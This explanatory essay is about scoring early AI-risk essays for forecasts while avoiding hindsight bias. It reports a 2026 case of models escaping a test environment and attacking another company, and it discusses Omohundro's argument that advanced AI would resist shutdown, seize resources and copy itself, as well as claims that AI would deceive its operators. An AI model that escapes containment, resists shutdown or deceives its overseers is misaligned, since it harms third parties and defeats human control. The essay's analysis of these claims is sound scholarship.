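# Recovering the forecasts implied by theoretical essays on AI without hindsight bias

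## What an implicit forecast is and why old essays on AI are being scored

Between about 2006 and 2014, a few researchers wrote essays and papers on what very capable AI systems might do and why they might be dangerous. They argued mostly from general principles about goals and rationality, and seldom gave dates or numbers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. People then reread the old essays to see whether the researchers had anticipated this.

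Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers saw the incident as the first real case of something researchers had long worried about. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) described a "told-you-so moment" for people who had warned of existential risk. It also reported the reply that OpenAI's staff had turned off some safeguards for the test, so the result should not have been very surprising. If so, those who foresaw it deserve less credit. Some readers had a language model grade the essays.

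Old essays on AI don't contain much to grade. In a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off and would "try to break into other machines and copy itself". He gave no year or probability, and he was talking about systems that had become "sufficiently powerful". Although this sounds like a correct forecast, nobody could have marked him wrong if nothing of the kind had happened by 2026, so it is unclear what he got right, if anything.

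To answer that, a reader has to recover the forecasts a text implies, using only what people could have known when it came out, and then compare them with later events. The restriction is meant to prevent hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists have shown this bias in experiments.

### The texts and their authors

Worry about machines outgrowing human control is older than any of these essays. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone trace it back to Alan Turing in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The current argument over who foresaw what is mostly about four later authors and the institute where two of them worked.

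Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" as a chapter for a collection on global catastrophes published in 2008. He argued that possible minds vary far more than human minds do, so people cannot guess what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place. He also argued that a safe AI would need motivations that its makers had deliberately chosen. He called such a system Friendly AI.

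In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, among other tendencies, tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources "unless explicitly counteracted". The paper became famous for arguing that this applies even when a system's goal is as harmless as winning at chess.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in 2012 that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience.

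Nate Soares joined MIRI in 2014 and, with Benja Fallenstein, wrote the research agenda that gave agent foundations its name. Agent foundations is research on the mathematical theory of idealised agents, meant as groundwork for making advanced AI safe. A typical problem is how an agent could justifiably trust a successor more capable than itself. Papers of this kind are the hardest to score because a theorem about an idealised agent holds regardless of what OpenAI's models do in 2026. Any forecast would have to come from the authors' reasons for thinking that the theorem would matter to real machines.

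### Forecasts, commitments and claims

Some of these writers denied that they were forecasting. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that "the critical challenge is not to predict" that AIs will attack humanity or cure cancer. He saw the task as bringing about one particular AI whose good effects people could legitimately assert. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short public statement for the institute, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) likewise disclaimed "the job of foretelling" whether things would go well or badly, because nobody would have reason to intervene if the outcome were already fixed. On timing, they wrote that they could not have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within the next few decades, but could not rule out unforeseen advances. Almost any arrival date would have been consistent with that position. Readers noticed this kind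 of vagueness well before 2026. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering a summary of Yudkowsky's views on the blog Econlib (2016), wished for an unconditional probability with a time frame.

Despite these denials, the same writers revealed expectations about the future. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky thought it more likely that people could solve the problem of Friendly AI but would not get around to it in time than that the problem was beyond human ability. This is a forecast, although it has no date by which it should have come true.

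A forecast in the ordinary sense is a statement about the future that is definite enough for a later reader to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It also includes a 1964 expectation of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which is hard to check despite its date because it is unclear what would have qualified.

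An implicit forecast is an expectation about the future that a text supports without stating it as a prediction. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote that people might inspect an AI and learn what it was trying to do, much as a look inside the chess computer Deep Blue might show that it searches for winning positions. They predicted nothing in that passage. A reader could still fairly take them to expect advanced AI whose makers can read its aims off the program. (Or perhaps they only hoped to build AI like that. The passage alone does not decide between the two.)

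A commitment is a statement, extracted from a text, that some possible observation would count against. For example, Yudkowsky wrote in his December 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". An intelligent system made from a fairly simple design, chiefly by adding data and computing power, would count against this claim.

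Commitments are either categorical or conditional. A categorical claim is an unconditional claim that something will happen, such as the 2010 statement's expectation that computer hardware would keep improving rapidly in the coming decades. A conditional claim is a claim that something will happen if a stated condition, the antecedent, is met. The title of the 2025 book that Soares co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a clear example. Human survival is not evidence against that claim as long as nobody has built "it".

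Omohundro's argument is conditional too. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. The word "should" makes this a claim about what would be rational for a chess player. It yields a forecast about machines only if we also assume that real machines will do what is rational given their goals. Omohundro supplied that premise in the 2008 lecture, where he said flatly that the robot "will" resist. Someone could therefore accept the 2016 sentence and reject the 2008 one.

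A vindication claim is a later statement that events have shown an earlier text to be right. People often extend this verdict to an author or a whole group. Three months before the OpenAI disclosure, Matthews (2026) reviewed his earlier scepticism about AI risk in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He wrote of the people he had doubted, "They were right to be open to that possibility." He credits them only with being open to an idea, so citing him as evidence that the old essays predicted events misstates his claim.

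### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodation, which means fitting the theory to a fact already known. Imre Lakatos held in 1970 that a research programme makes progress only if its successive theories predict novel facts, which earlier knowledge gave no reason to expect, and some of those predictions turn out true. A programme is degenerating if its defenders only patch it to keep up with the data. But if "novel" just means "not yet known", Einstein's 1915 derivation of the drift in Mercury's orbit from general relativity would have counted for nothing, because astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Elie Zahar therefore proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if explaining it was not part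 of the problem the theory was built to solve. Mercury's drift then supports general relativity, since on Zahar's account Einstein was working on a different problem. But this makes the verdict depend on what the theorist was thinking. From the late 1970s on, John Worrall looked instead at how the fact was used to construct the theory. If a theory leaves some quantity open and the theorist uses an observation to fix its value, the observation supports this version of the theory over versions with other values, but it doesn't support the core idea they all share, because a different observation would simply have fixed a different value.

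An old essay can be fitted to later events through the way it is interpreted. Omohundro could not have built a 2008 lecture to fit the events of 2026, but nobody scores the lecture as a whole. They score a sentence that some reader has drawn from it, and the reader may have done so in August 2026. In that case, the event has fixed the interpretation, which is the open quantity in Worrall's sense.

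Omohundro said that AIs will want to acquire basic resources, which he glossed as space, time, free energy and matter. A reader scoring that forecast has to decide whether access to another company's servers counts. One who says yes because that is what OpenAI's models went after has fitted the text to the news. Another may say yes because, earlier in the same lecture, Omohundro had the chess robot breaking into other machines and stealing resources. That argument relies only on the 2008 text and would have been just as good in 2009, so only the second reader has found a prediction that the events of 2026 can test. This is why readers have to settle what the text predicted before they can apply any criterion of novelty, whether Lakatos's or either of the later ones.

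### Two opposite mistakes

A reader who skips that stage can err in either direction, and Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter illustrates both errors within a page. He remarked there that some early researchers had believed an artificial neural network trained by backpropagation would be "intelligent", and he compared their wishful thinking to alchemy. He was criticizing their grounds, because he thought they had no account of why the method should produce intelligence and expected good results without a reason. That criticism can be right even if the networks work. Developers now use backpropagation to train language models, so a reader could mistake his remark for a failed forecast that neural networks would never achieve much. If Yudkowsky did underrate them, his 2008 commitment to architecture and deep insight is better evidence.

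Readers could make the opposite mistake with a passage shortly after the remark about alchemy, by scoring it as a successful forecast. Yudkowsky described AI arising from an accumulation of working algorithms, with its makers having "no deep understanding of how the combined system works". Many people would accept that as a description of how companies build AI now. But he introduced it as "one path" to catastrophe among others and did not say how likely he thought it was, and an author who lists enough paths will include the one that happens. The passage deserves some credit, since plenty of people writing about AI in 2006 listed no such path, but less than if he had called it the probable one.

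Critics have also read Omohundro's claim as more specific than some of his words allow. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, takes him to be arguing about AIs "of the kind we already have". On that reading, any chess program that has let someone switch it off refutes him. The reading seems unfair, because the abstract of the 2008 paper restricts the claim to "sufficiently advanced" systems. But it has some basis, because Omohundro said in the lecture that his argument covered all the systems discussed at the conference, provided they became powerful enough. It is unclear how far that condition can protect the claim, since no threshold is stated and a defender can always say that a well-behaved system was not advanced enough.

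Picking examples makes both mistakes worse. Open Philanthropy observed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few old forecasts that look prescient in hindsight, while people who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Believers could cite the machine in Omohundro's lecture that breaks into other machines, and sceptics could cite its claim that self-improving systems will be driven towards an explicit utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes and that the system protects from change. Nobody has found such a formula inside the language models of 2026.

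The best protection would be to have the whole job done by blind readers, people who interpret a text or judge an outcome without seeing the information that could bias the judgment. For events as famous as those of July 2026 such people are scarce, so the order of work has to supply some of the protection, by putting off the comparison with events for as long as possible:

1. Extract the commitments from the text as it stood when it appeared, and write beside each one the observation that would count against it.
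2. Check them against contemporaneous records, meaning dated documents from before the outcome that show what the author meant or how readers understood the text. Keep any rival reading, a different interpretation of the same passage that informed readers held.
3. Separate the categorical claims from the conditional ones, and spell out each antecedent fully enough that someone can later check whether it held.
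4. Estimate the inferred probability of each claim, which is the probability a reader thinks the text expresses, whatever that reader personally believes.
5. Compare the claims with events, using judges who have not seen who made them, and look for temporal leakage, the seepage of later information into judgments meant to rest on earlier information only.
6. Take up the vindication claims last, and ask of each whether the thing it praises is among the commitments on the list.

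## How knowing the outcome changes what readers find in a text

The comparison with events comes later because people who know how something turned out find it very hard to read as if they did not. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975. He asked people to read a short text and judge what it made likely, much as someone does when scoring an old essay.

### Reading with the ending attached

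In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel four passages of about 150 words each. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Its four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence that presented one of the endings as the true outcome, with a different ending for each group, so three of these groups got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending was, given the passage.

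Among English-speaking students, those who got no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21% without an ending and 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the four passages, and in every one, students who read an ending rated it as more likely than students who got none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Most of the reported endings were false, so the students can't simply have been noticing where the facts in the passage really led.

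Fischhoff also asked students to rate how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One statement was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, against 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those given no ending. The statement that the campaign began in November 1814 and "was not glorious" showed the opposite pattern, with an average of 5.89 from students who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.61 from those who believed the British had. These ratings matter more than the probabilities for anyone rereading old essays, because they show that knowing the ending changed which parts of the same text looked important. In two of the tests, Fischhoff also asked students how much they had relied on the passage. Those who knew an ending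 said they had relied less on the passage and more on what they knew from elsewhere.

Learning how an event ended can be a good reason to revise an estimate of how likely that ending was. If the Gurkhas won, perhaps the mountains mattered more than a reader would have guessed. Fischhoff accepted that his students might have learned something in this way, but two further experiments showed that they could not set that knowledge aside and that they attributed it to people who lacked it. In the second experiment, he told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In the third, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and their guesses again favored the reported ending, by 8.7 points. The third experiment is the closest to the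 problem here, because a critic of Omohundro's 2008 lecture has to say what an audience in 2008 could have taken from it.

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Students estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% when the two tasks were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events they believed had not happened, 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not reliably different from chance. If essayists are like these students, they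 will more consistently overstate the probabilities they gave to events that happened than understate the probabilities they gave to events that didn't. They have also had to remember their forecasts for much longer than six months.

### How large the effect is

Pooled over the studies available in 1991, the effect was small, with a correlation of 0.17. That is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.35, where d is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Later replications of the early experiments have found both larger and smaller effects. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the second of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about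 73% of those who don't. The same team also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which people judged the results of scientific studies. They found a d of 0.40 with 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

The first of those entries also lists two failures to replicate. In the more recent one, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. So the 10.8 points from 1975 are not a known correction that readers can subtract from a judgement about an essay.

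None of these experiments used a text like Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, and there are reasons to expect a larger effect there. In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) concluded that the bias grows when people can explain the outcome with a good causal story. In *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which participants read about a fictional battle, learned who had won, and got one further fact. When the fact was relevant, such as the winner's superior discipline, participants overestimated how likely the result would have seemed to someone who did not know it, but they did not when the fact was irrelevant, such as which side had marched west. When the disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and participants thought a reader who did not know the result would have expected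 that side to win.

Theoretical essays on AI consist largely of causal explanations. Omohundro explained why a machine would want resources and what it would do to get them, so a reader in 2026 who learns what an AI system did already has an explanation for it. A bare list of possible accidents would probably cause less hindsight bias.

### The author, the critic and the newcomer

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. The first is distorted memory, as when people wrongly recall having predicted an outcome. The second is a sense of inevitability, the belief that the outcome had to happen. The third is a sense of foreseeability, the belief that one knew, or could have known, that it would happen. The components are partly independent, and their effect on a reader depends on how that reader comes to the text.

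An author looking back on an essay is subject to all three. Distorted memory affects both what he thinks he meant and how confident he thinks he was. If asked in 2026 whether "resources" covered another company's servers, he could sincerely remember having had servers in mind even if he had not. His memory could have changed even if he had never heard of the incident. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) retested a 2023 finding that people misremember their earlier estimates after learning facts about other things in the same domain. Anyone who has followed AI since 2008 has learned many such facts.

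The sense that an outcome was foreseeable affects how an author remembers his reasons for what he wrote. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells, whose participants watched a video about a couple and guessed which of the two had been unfaithful. Those who then heard that they had guessed right were more likely to say that they had watched closely and that the video had supported their guess well. They also rated themselves as better judges of people. An author whose passage seems to have come true may remember a stronger argument than the one he published.

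People's motives can affect whether they say they saw an outcome coming. Those who controlled something that went badly tend to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to claim that they did. Roese and Vohs propose this to reconcile conflicting studies, so it is less secure than the basic effect. If it is right, essayists should be more likely to say they predicted what happened, and engineers at the companies more likely to say they were surprised, whatever either group thought beforehand.

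A critic who read an essay years ago and returns to it after the event may misremember the earlier reading. Roese and Vohs cite a study by Carli in which people read an account of a romantic encounter and some of them learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details of the account in ways that fitted the ending. A critic who works from memory, or from notes made after the event, may similarly score sentences that the essay does not contain.

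The sense of inevitability is harder for a critic to handle because it can bias the verdict in either direction. It can make the author's argument seem to lead straight to the event, which raises the credit he gets. It can also make the event seem so obvious that predicting it was no achievement. There is no reason to assume that these two errors cancel out. The reply that the disabled safeguards made the July 2026 incident unsurprising may be an example of the second error, though it may also be correct. To find out, one would need to know what people who had heard about the test and its disabled safeguards expected before it ran.

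Readers who first open the essay after the event are still prone to hindsight bias, even though they have no earlier judgement to distort. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no predictions before Nixon's trips what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned in much the same way towards what they believed had happened. Like Fischhoff's original readers, newcomers to the essay know the outcome from the start. Often they also lack the whole passage, because they come to the essay through a quotation that somebody chose after the event.

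### How an outcome selects a meaning

Fischhoff measured how likely readers found different endings and how relevant they found statements about the case. He did not ask what any phrase meant, so applying his results to interpretation is an extrapolation. However, he suggested that people take in an outcome by fitting it together with everything else they know about the case, and that the shifts in relevance might reflect changes in what the statements meant to them.

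An invented example shows how this could work on an essay. Suppose a text from 2009 contained the sentence "A sufficiently capable system will not stay within the bounds its designers set for it." In one possible history, a system breaks out of its test environment. In another, no system breaks out, but a program built to translate documents turns out to be good at writing software and drafting contracts, and within a few years people use it mostly for those tasks.

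Readers in the first history will take "bounds" to mean security barriers, while readers in the second will take it to mean the range of tasks the designers had in mind. Both groups can quote the sentence accurately and call it a successful forecast, but the two readings predict different things. A capable system that could leave its test environment but stays there would be evidence against the first reading and irrelevant to the second. The evidence against the second would be capable systems that remained as narrow as their designers intended.

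The effect on a score can be large even when the reader makes no other mistake. Say that a reader in 2009 finds the two senses equally plausible, and thinks the author is 90% confident of the claim in whichever sense he meant it. If he meant the second sense, the sentence has no bearing on break-outs, and the reader falls back on a background figure of 10%. The probability of a break-out that this reader gets from the sentence is then

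0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

After a break-out, the first sense comes to mind more easily, and the reader gives it 80%. The figure becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The reader now credits the author with 24 more points of foresight, only because they interpret the text differently. Their views of how confident the author was and how likely break-outs were in general have not changed.

Knowing the outcome affects which passages readers consider important, as well as how they interpret them. For example, the same essay might also have said, "Most early accidents will be dull ones, such as a controller misreading a sensor." After a break-out, readers would take the sentence about bounds as the thesis and the one about sensors as a concession. If a faulty sensor had started a factory fire instead, they would quote the sentence about sensors and treat the other as rhetoric. Similarly,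 the British officers' caution seemed important mainly to readers who thought the British had won.

Using the outcome to interpret an essay makes scoring its forecasts circular. The score is supposed to establish whether the author was well informed about the future, and a reader who chooses one sense of a phrase because it came true has already assumed that he was. For other purposes, the outcome can be some evidence of what the author meant, because a well-informed author is more likely to have meant something true than something false. A historian who already trusted the author might reasonably let it influence the interpretation a little.

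### What reduces the bias

Telling people to avoid hindsight bias does very little. Yudkowsky (2007), *Hindsight bias*, a blog post written a year after he drafted his chapter on AI risk, describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had decided not to hire a watchman for a drawbridge. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who knew about the flood but were told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% found it negligent. Yudkowsky concluded, "You have to write down your predictions in advance."

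Blank, Musch and Pohl's (2007) overview of three decades of work, *Hindsight Bias*, also found that warnings had limited success and that reducing the bias substantially usually takes a lot of effort. According to Bernstein and colleagues, discrediting the answer that people have learned does remove the bias. Researchers can do that with trivia questions in a laboratory, but not with an incident that OpenAI itself disclosed.

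Expertise may not reduce hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs compare two meta-analyses. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found that experts showed less of the bias, but Guilbault and colleagues (2004), who used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. AI researchers will catch technical errors that lay readers would miss, but there is no good reason to think they will be better at ignoring what happened up to July 2026.

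The remedy for hindsight bias with the best record is to consider the opposite by explaining how things could have turned out otherwise. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which Arkes and colleagues asked some physicians to give a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might have been correct. Those physicians showed less hindsight bias than physicians who weren't asked to do this, though they still showed some.

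Trying to list many alternative outcomes may make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students Fischhoff's Gurkha passage and asked how likely one side had been to win. Students who did not know who had won put the chance at 48% on average, and those who knew that this side had won put it at 58%. Among students who knew the winner, those who also listed two ways the other side could have won said 54%, while those who tried to list ten said 68%. This may be because ten ways are hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. The evidence is weak, because each group had only about twenty students and the 54% did not differ significantly from either the 48% or the 58%. Still, Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, and following that advice has no downside.

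A procedure for recovering forecasts from old essays needs more than careful, well-meaning readers. If no blind reader is available, a reader can extract the commitments from the whole text, rather than from a set of quotations, before comparing them with what happened. Fischhoff's second experiment makes clear that this doesn't remove the effect of already knowing the outcome, but it stops the interpretation from drifting further during the comparison and gives other people something definite to check.

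What an author or his readers wrote at the time should count for more than what the author now remembers meaning, even when nobody doubts his honesty. For each passage that seems to fit the event, the reader should describe two other possible outcomes and ask what the passage would have seemed to mean after each. If a word such as "bounds" would have seemed to mean something else, the reader should list both senses.

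## Extracting commitments from an essay

Readers who know the outcome can bias a list of commitments towards it without noticing. They can pick the texts that suit them, copy out only the memorable sentences, or paraphrase a cautious claim as a bold one. A fixed procedure removes most, but not all, of these choices.

The main example is the research agenda that gave agent foundations its name, because it contains few forecasts and exists in two versions. The original is Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), and the revision is their *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed the title in 2016, ahead of publication in a 2017 anthology, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

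### The procedure, step by step

The reader first chooses the texts by a rule that would give anyone else the same set. For the agenda, a suitable rule would be "the overview and the six supporting papers it refers to", which MIRI listed by title. "MIRI's most important papers" would be a bad rule, because what seems important in 2026 depends on what has happened since. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2019 study of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, picked documents for a follow-up study by written criteria. The two compulsory criteria were that the authors were trying to say which events were more likely, rather than just to "paint possible futures", and that they looked at least ten years ahead. The follow-up had a public plan, and Muehlhauser disclosed the change when one of the planned documents turned out not to fit. Most agent foundations papers would fail his first criterion,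 so a rule for them has to go by author, institute or date.

The reader then reads each text from start to finish and copies every sentence that might be a claim about the world, including the dull ones. Sentences that turn out to commit the author to nothing stay on the list, marked as such, so that anyone can later tell whether five commitments came from ten sentences or five hundred.

The list should keep the author's own words, with any paraphrase beside them. The follow-up study misread forecasts by treating every one as a claim about when something would first happen. A forecast from 1975 described the deep-space communication stations that would exist in 1985. The study marked it as wrong by 13 years, on the grounds that those stations already existed in 1972. Another forecast, from 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true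 figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast as incorrect because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

Each entry also needs a date and a version, because someone who mixes versions can choose, for each claim, whichever wording fits events better. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote "We argue" that smarter-than-human systems would by default have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators. In the revision they changed this to "We expect", which is more plainly a forecast. Other changes made the text more cautious. In the 2014 introduction, they asked whether such systems might share resources with people and answered "Likely not", but in the revision they wrote only that artificial agents "would not automatically acquire" a human sense of fairness or compassion. They also first wrote that in safety-critical applications "it is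 crucial that the theory come first", and later asked only for "certain theoretical insights" to come first.

Finally, the reader asks what observation would have surprised someone who believed the sentence when it appeared. If there is none, the sentence is not a commitment. Where the author left a threshold vague, the reader should set one, or list several, before comparing the forecast with what happened, so that the outcome doesn't influence the choice. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

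Vague wording was one of seven obstacles Muehlhauser met when he tried to judge old long-range forecasts. The data needed to check a forecast may also be missing or inconsistent. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, there is usually no simple baseline forecast to compare theirs with, and it is unclear how hard they were trying to be accurate. Few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others, and it is hard to know whether the lessons from those studies apply to other kinds of forecasts. Careful extraction helps with the vagueness and reveals missing data early, but does little about the other five obstacles.

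### Which kinds of sentence commit an author to anything

Most sentences in a theoretical essay are not forecasts. In the table below, every example but the last comes from the 2014 agenda. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the last, a forecast Yudkowsky made in 2001 about his own team's AI.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
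| Definition | An "aligned" system is a smarter-than-human one that reliably pursues beneficial goals | Nothing |
| Problem statement | "How can an intelligent agent be safely incentivized to have a low impact?" | Nothing that an AI system does |
| Thought experiment | An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate, against an exact copy of itself | Nothing, unless the author adds that real systems will face something similar |
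| Possibility claim | Superintelligent machines "might find strategies" their programmers never imagined | Only strong evidence that this cannot happen |
| Claim about a tendency | Intelligent optimisation processes "often find unexpected ways" to meet their criterion | Many such processes that find only the expected ways |
| Claim about a mechanism | An agent penalised for deception would look for ways around the technical definition of "deception" | A capable agent that such a penalty makes honest |
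| Forecast | The AI will "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020" | No such AI by the end of 2020 |

A commitment is stronger the more it rules out. Possibility claims rule out very little, so an author deserves little credit when one comes true, except perhaps for raising a possibility that others had dismissed. Tendency claims rule out more, but words like "often" and "by default" allow for exceptions, so a single case can't confirm or refute them. A mechanism claim can be quite strong even without a date, because it specifies what would follow from a particular design or intervention, which someone can try. A dated forecast is usually the easiest to check.

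An essay can use the same example to support claims of different strength. Soares and Fallenstein describe a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by trial and selection) tasked with making an oscillator. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. They first conclude from this that search processes "have the ability" to use resources in unexpected ways. Six pages later, they refer to the example again and say such processes "often" do so. A reader who recorded only the first passage would miss the stronger claim about how often this happens.

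*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws the same distinction for Omohundro's paper on AI drives. It separates a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. It argues that Omohundro's paper worked much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Anyone scoring Omohundro has to choose one of these claims before looking at events, or record both. Otherwise the scorer can credit him with the strong claim if AIs show these drives, but hold him only to the weak claim if they don't.

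Essays often state a commitment near a thought experiment. After describing a game against an exact copy, Soares and Fallenstein add that the questions it raises are "pertinent in reality", because practical agents will have to deal with others who can partly predict them. That claim belongs on the list of commitments, but the game does not, because it only helps explain the claim.

### How Armstrong and colleagues judged Dreyfus

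The closest precedent for this kind of extraction is the paper by Armstrong and colleagues. They counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, whether it concerned a date, a scenario, a plan or the field in general. They extracted predictions from five famous texts, looked for hidden assumptions, and asked how far readers should have trusted each author's expertise. They advised looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of an argument, without broadening claims one dislikes or narrowing claims one favours.

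One of the five texts was "Alchemy and AI", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, comparing AI research to alchemy. As Armstrong and colleagues read it, Dreyfus claimed that AI research went through cycles of early success, lofty promises, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, so the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, that people relied on context and recognised objects through unconscious processes, and that they worked very differently from computers. Armstrong and colleagues called these claims "astoundingly prescient" and said that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons.

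Armstrong and colleagues also thought that Dreyfus had pushed his claims too far. He had written that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. Since then, computers had beaten all humans at chess and at the quiz show Jeopardy, and could translate most passages understandably. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues saw no reason to accept this reinterpretation because the 1965 text suggested otherwise. They concluded that events had partly vindicated him, but that people in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt him, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts on little more than his own judgement.

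Armstrong and colleagues cited Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias, but the bias could still have affected their verdict on Dreyfus, because they judged him themselves, knowing who he was and how AI had developed. They recommend assessing a non-expert's predictions without knowing the author, or at least imagining that someone else wrote them, but they do not report doing either for Dreyfus. They also do not give a full list of his claims, so a reader cannot tell how many they left out. They mention his distrust of heuristics only in a footnote, as a minor error. Heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding solutions, were central to AI research in 1965, so a reader then might not have thought the error minor.

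Hindsight could also have influenced how the claim about language was extracted. If Dreyfus meant that computers would struggle with ambiguity for decades, he was right. If he meant that digital computers would never cope with it, the Jeopardy result already counted against him when Armstrong and colleagues submitted their paper in March 2013, and language models count against him far more now. They gave him credit for noticing the difficulty and criticised him for treating it as a limit. Both judgements are reasonable, but a different reader could have recorded a single claim about language and marked it false. Outside readers might have raised this, but Armstrong explained in *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog post presenting the Dreyfus case, that deadlines had kept him and his colleagues from asking for feedback before they submitted the paper.

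They stretched the method further with the philosopher John Searle. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions that let him answer questions in Chinese. Searle concluded that a program could behave just like a person and still understand nothing. This sets no limit on what AI can do, so Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the arguments and intuitions around it:

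- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- The AI researchers of Searle's time, who worked mainly with logic and symbols, were wrongly crediting their programs with understanding and would not succeed.
- A project that used brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than an otherwise equal one that copied only the functions of the mind.

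They judged the first two correct and the third too early to call. But the first is only that something "may help", so it could hardly have failed. The second is a real commitment, but they extracted it after the symbolic approach had declined, and someone working in 1981 might have drawn a different list from the same paper. They accept that an author might reject the predictions others extract from his work. Such predictions are fine for testing whether an idea is good, but they are a poor basis for saying what Searle foresaw.

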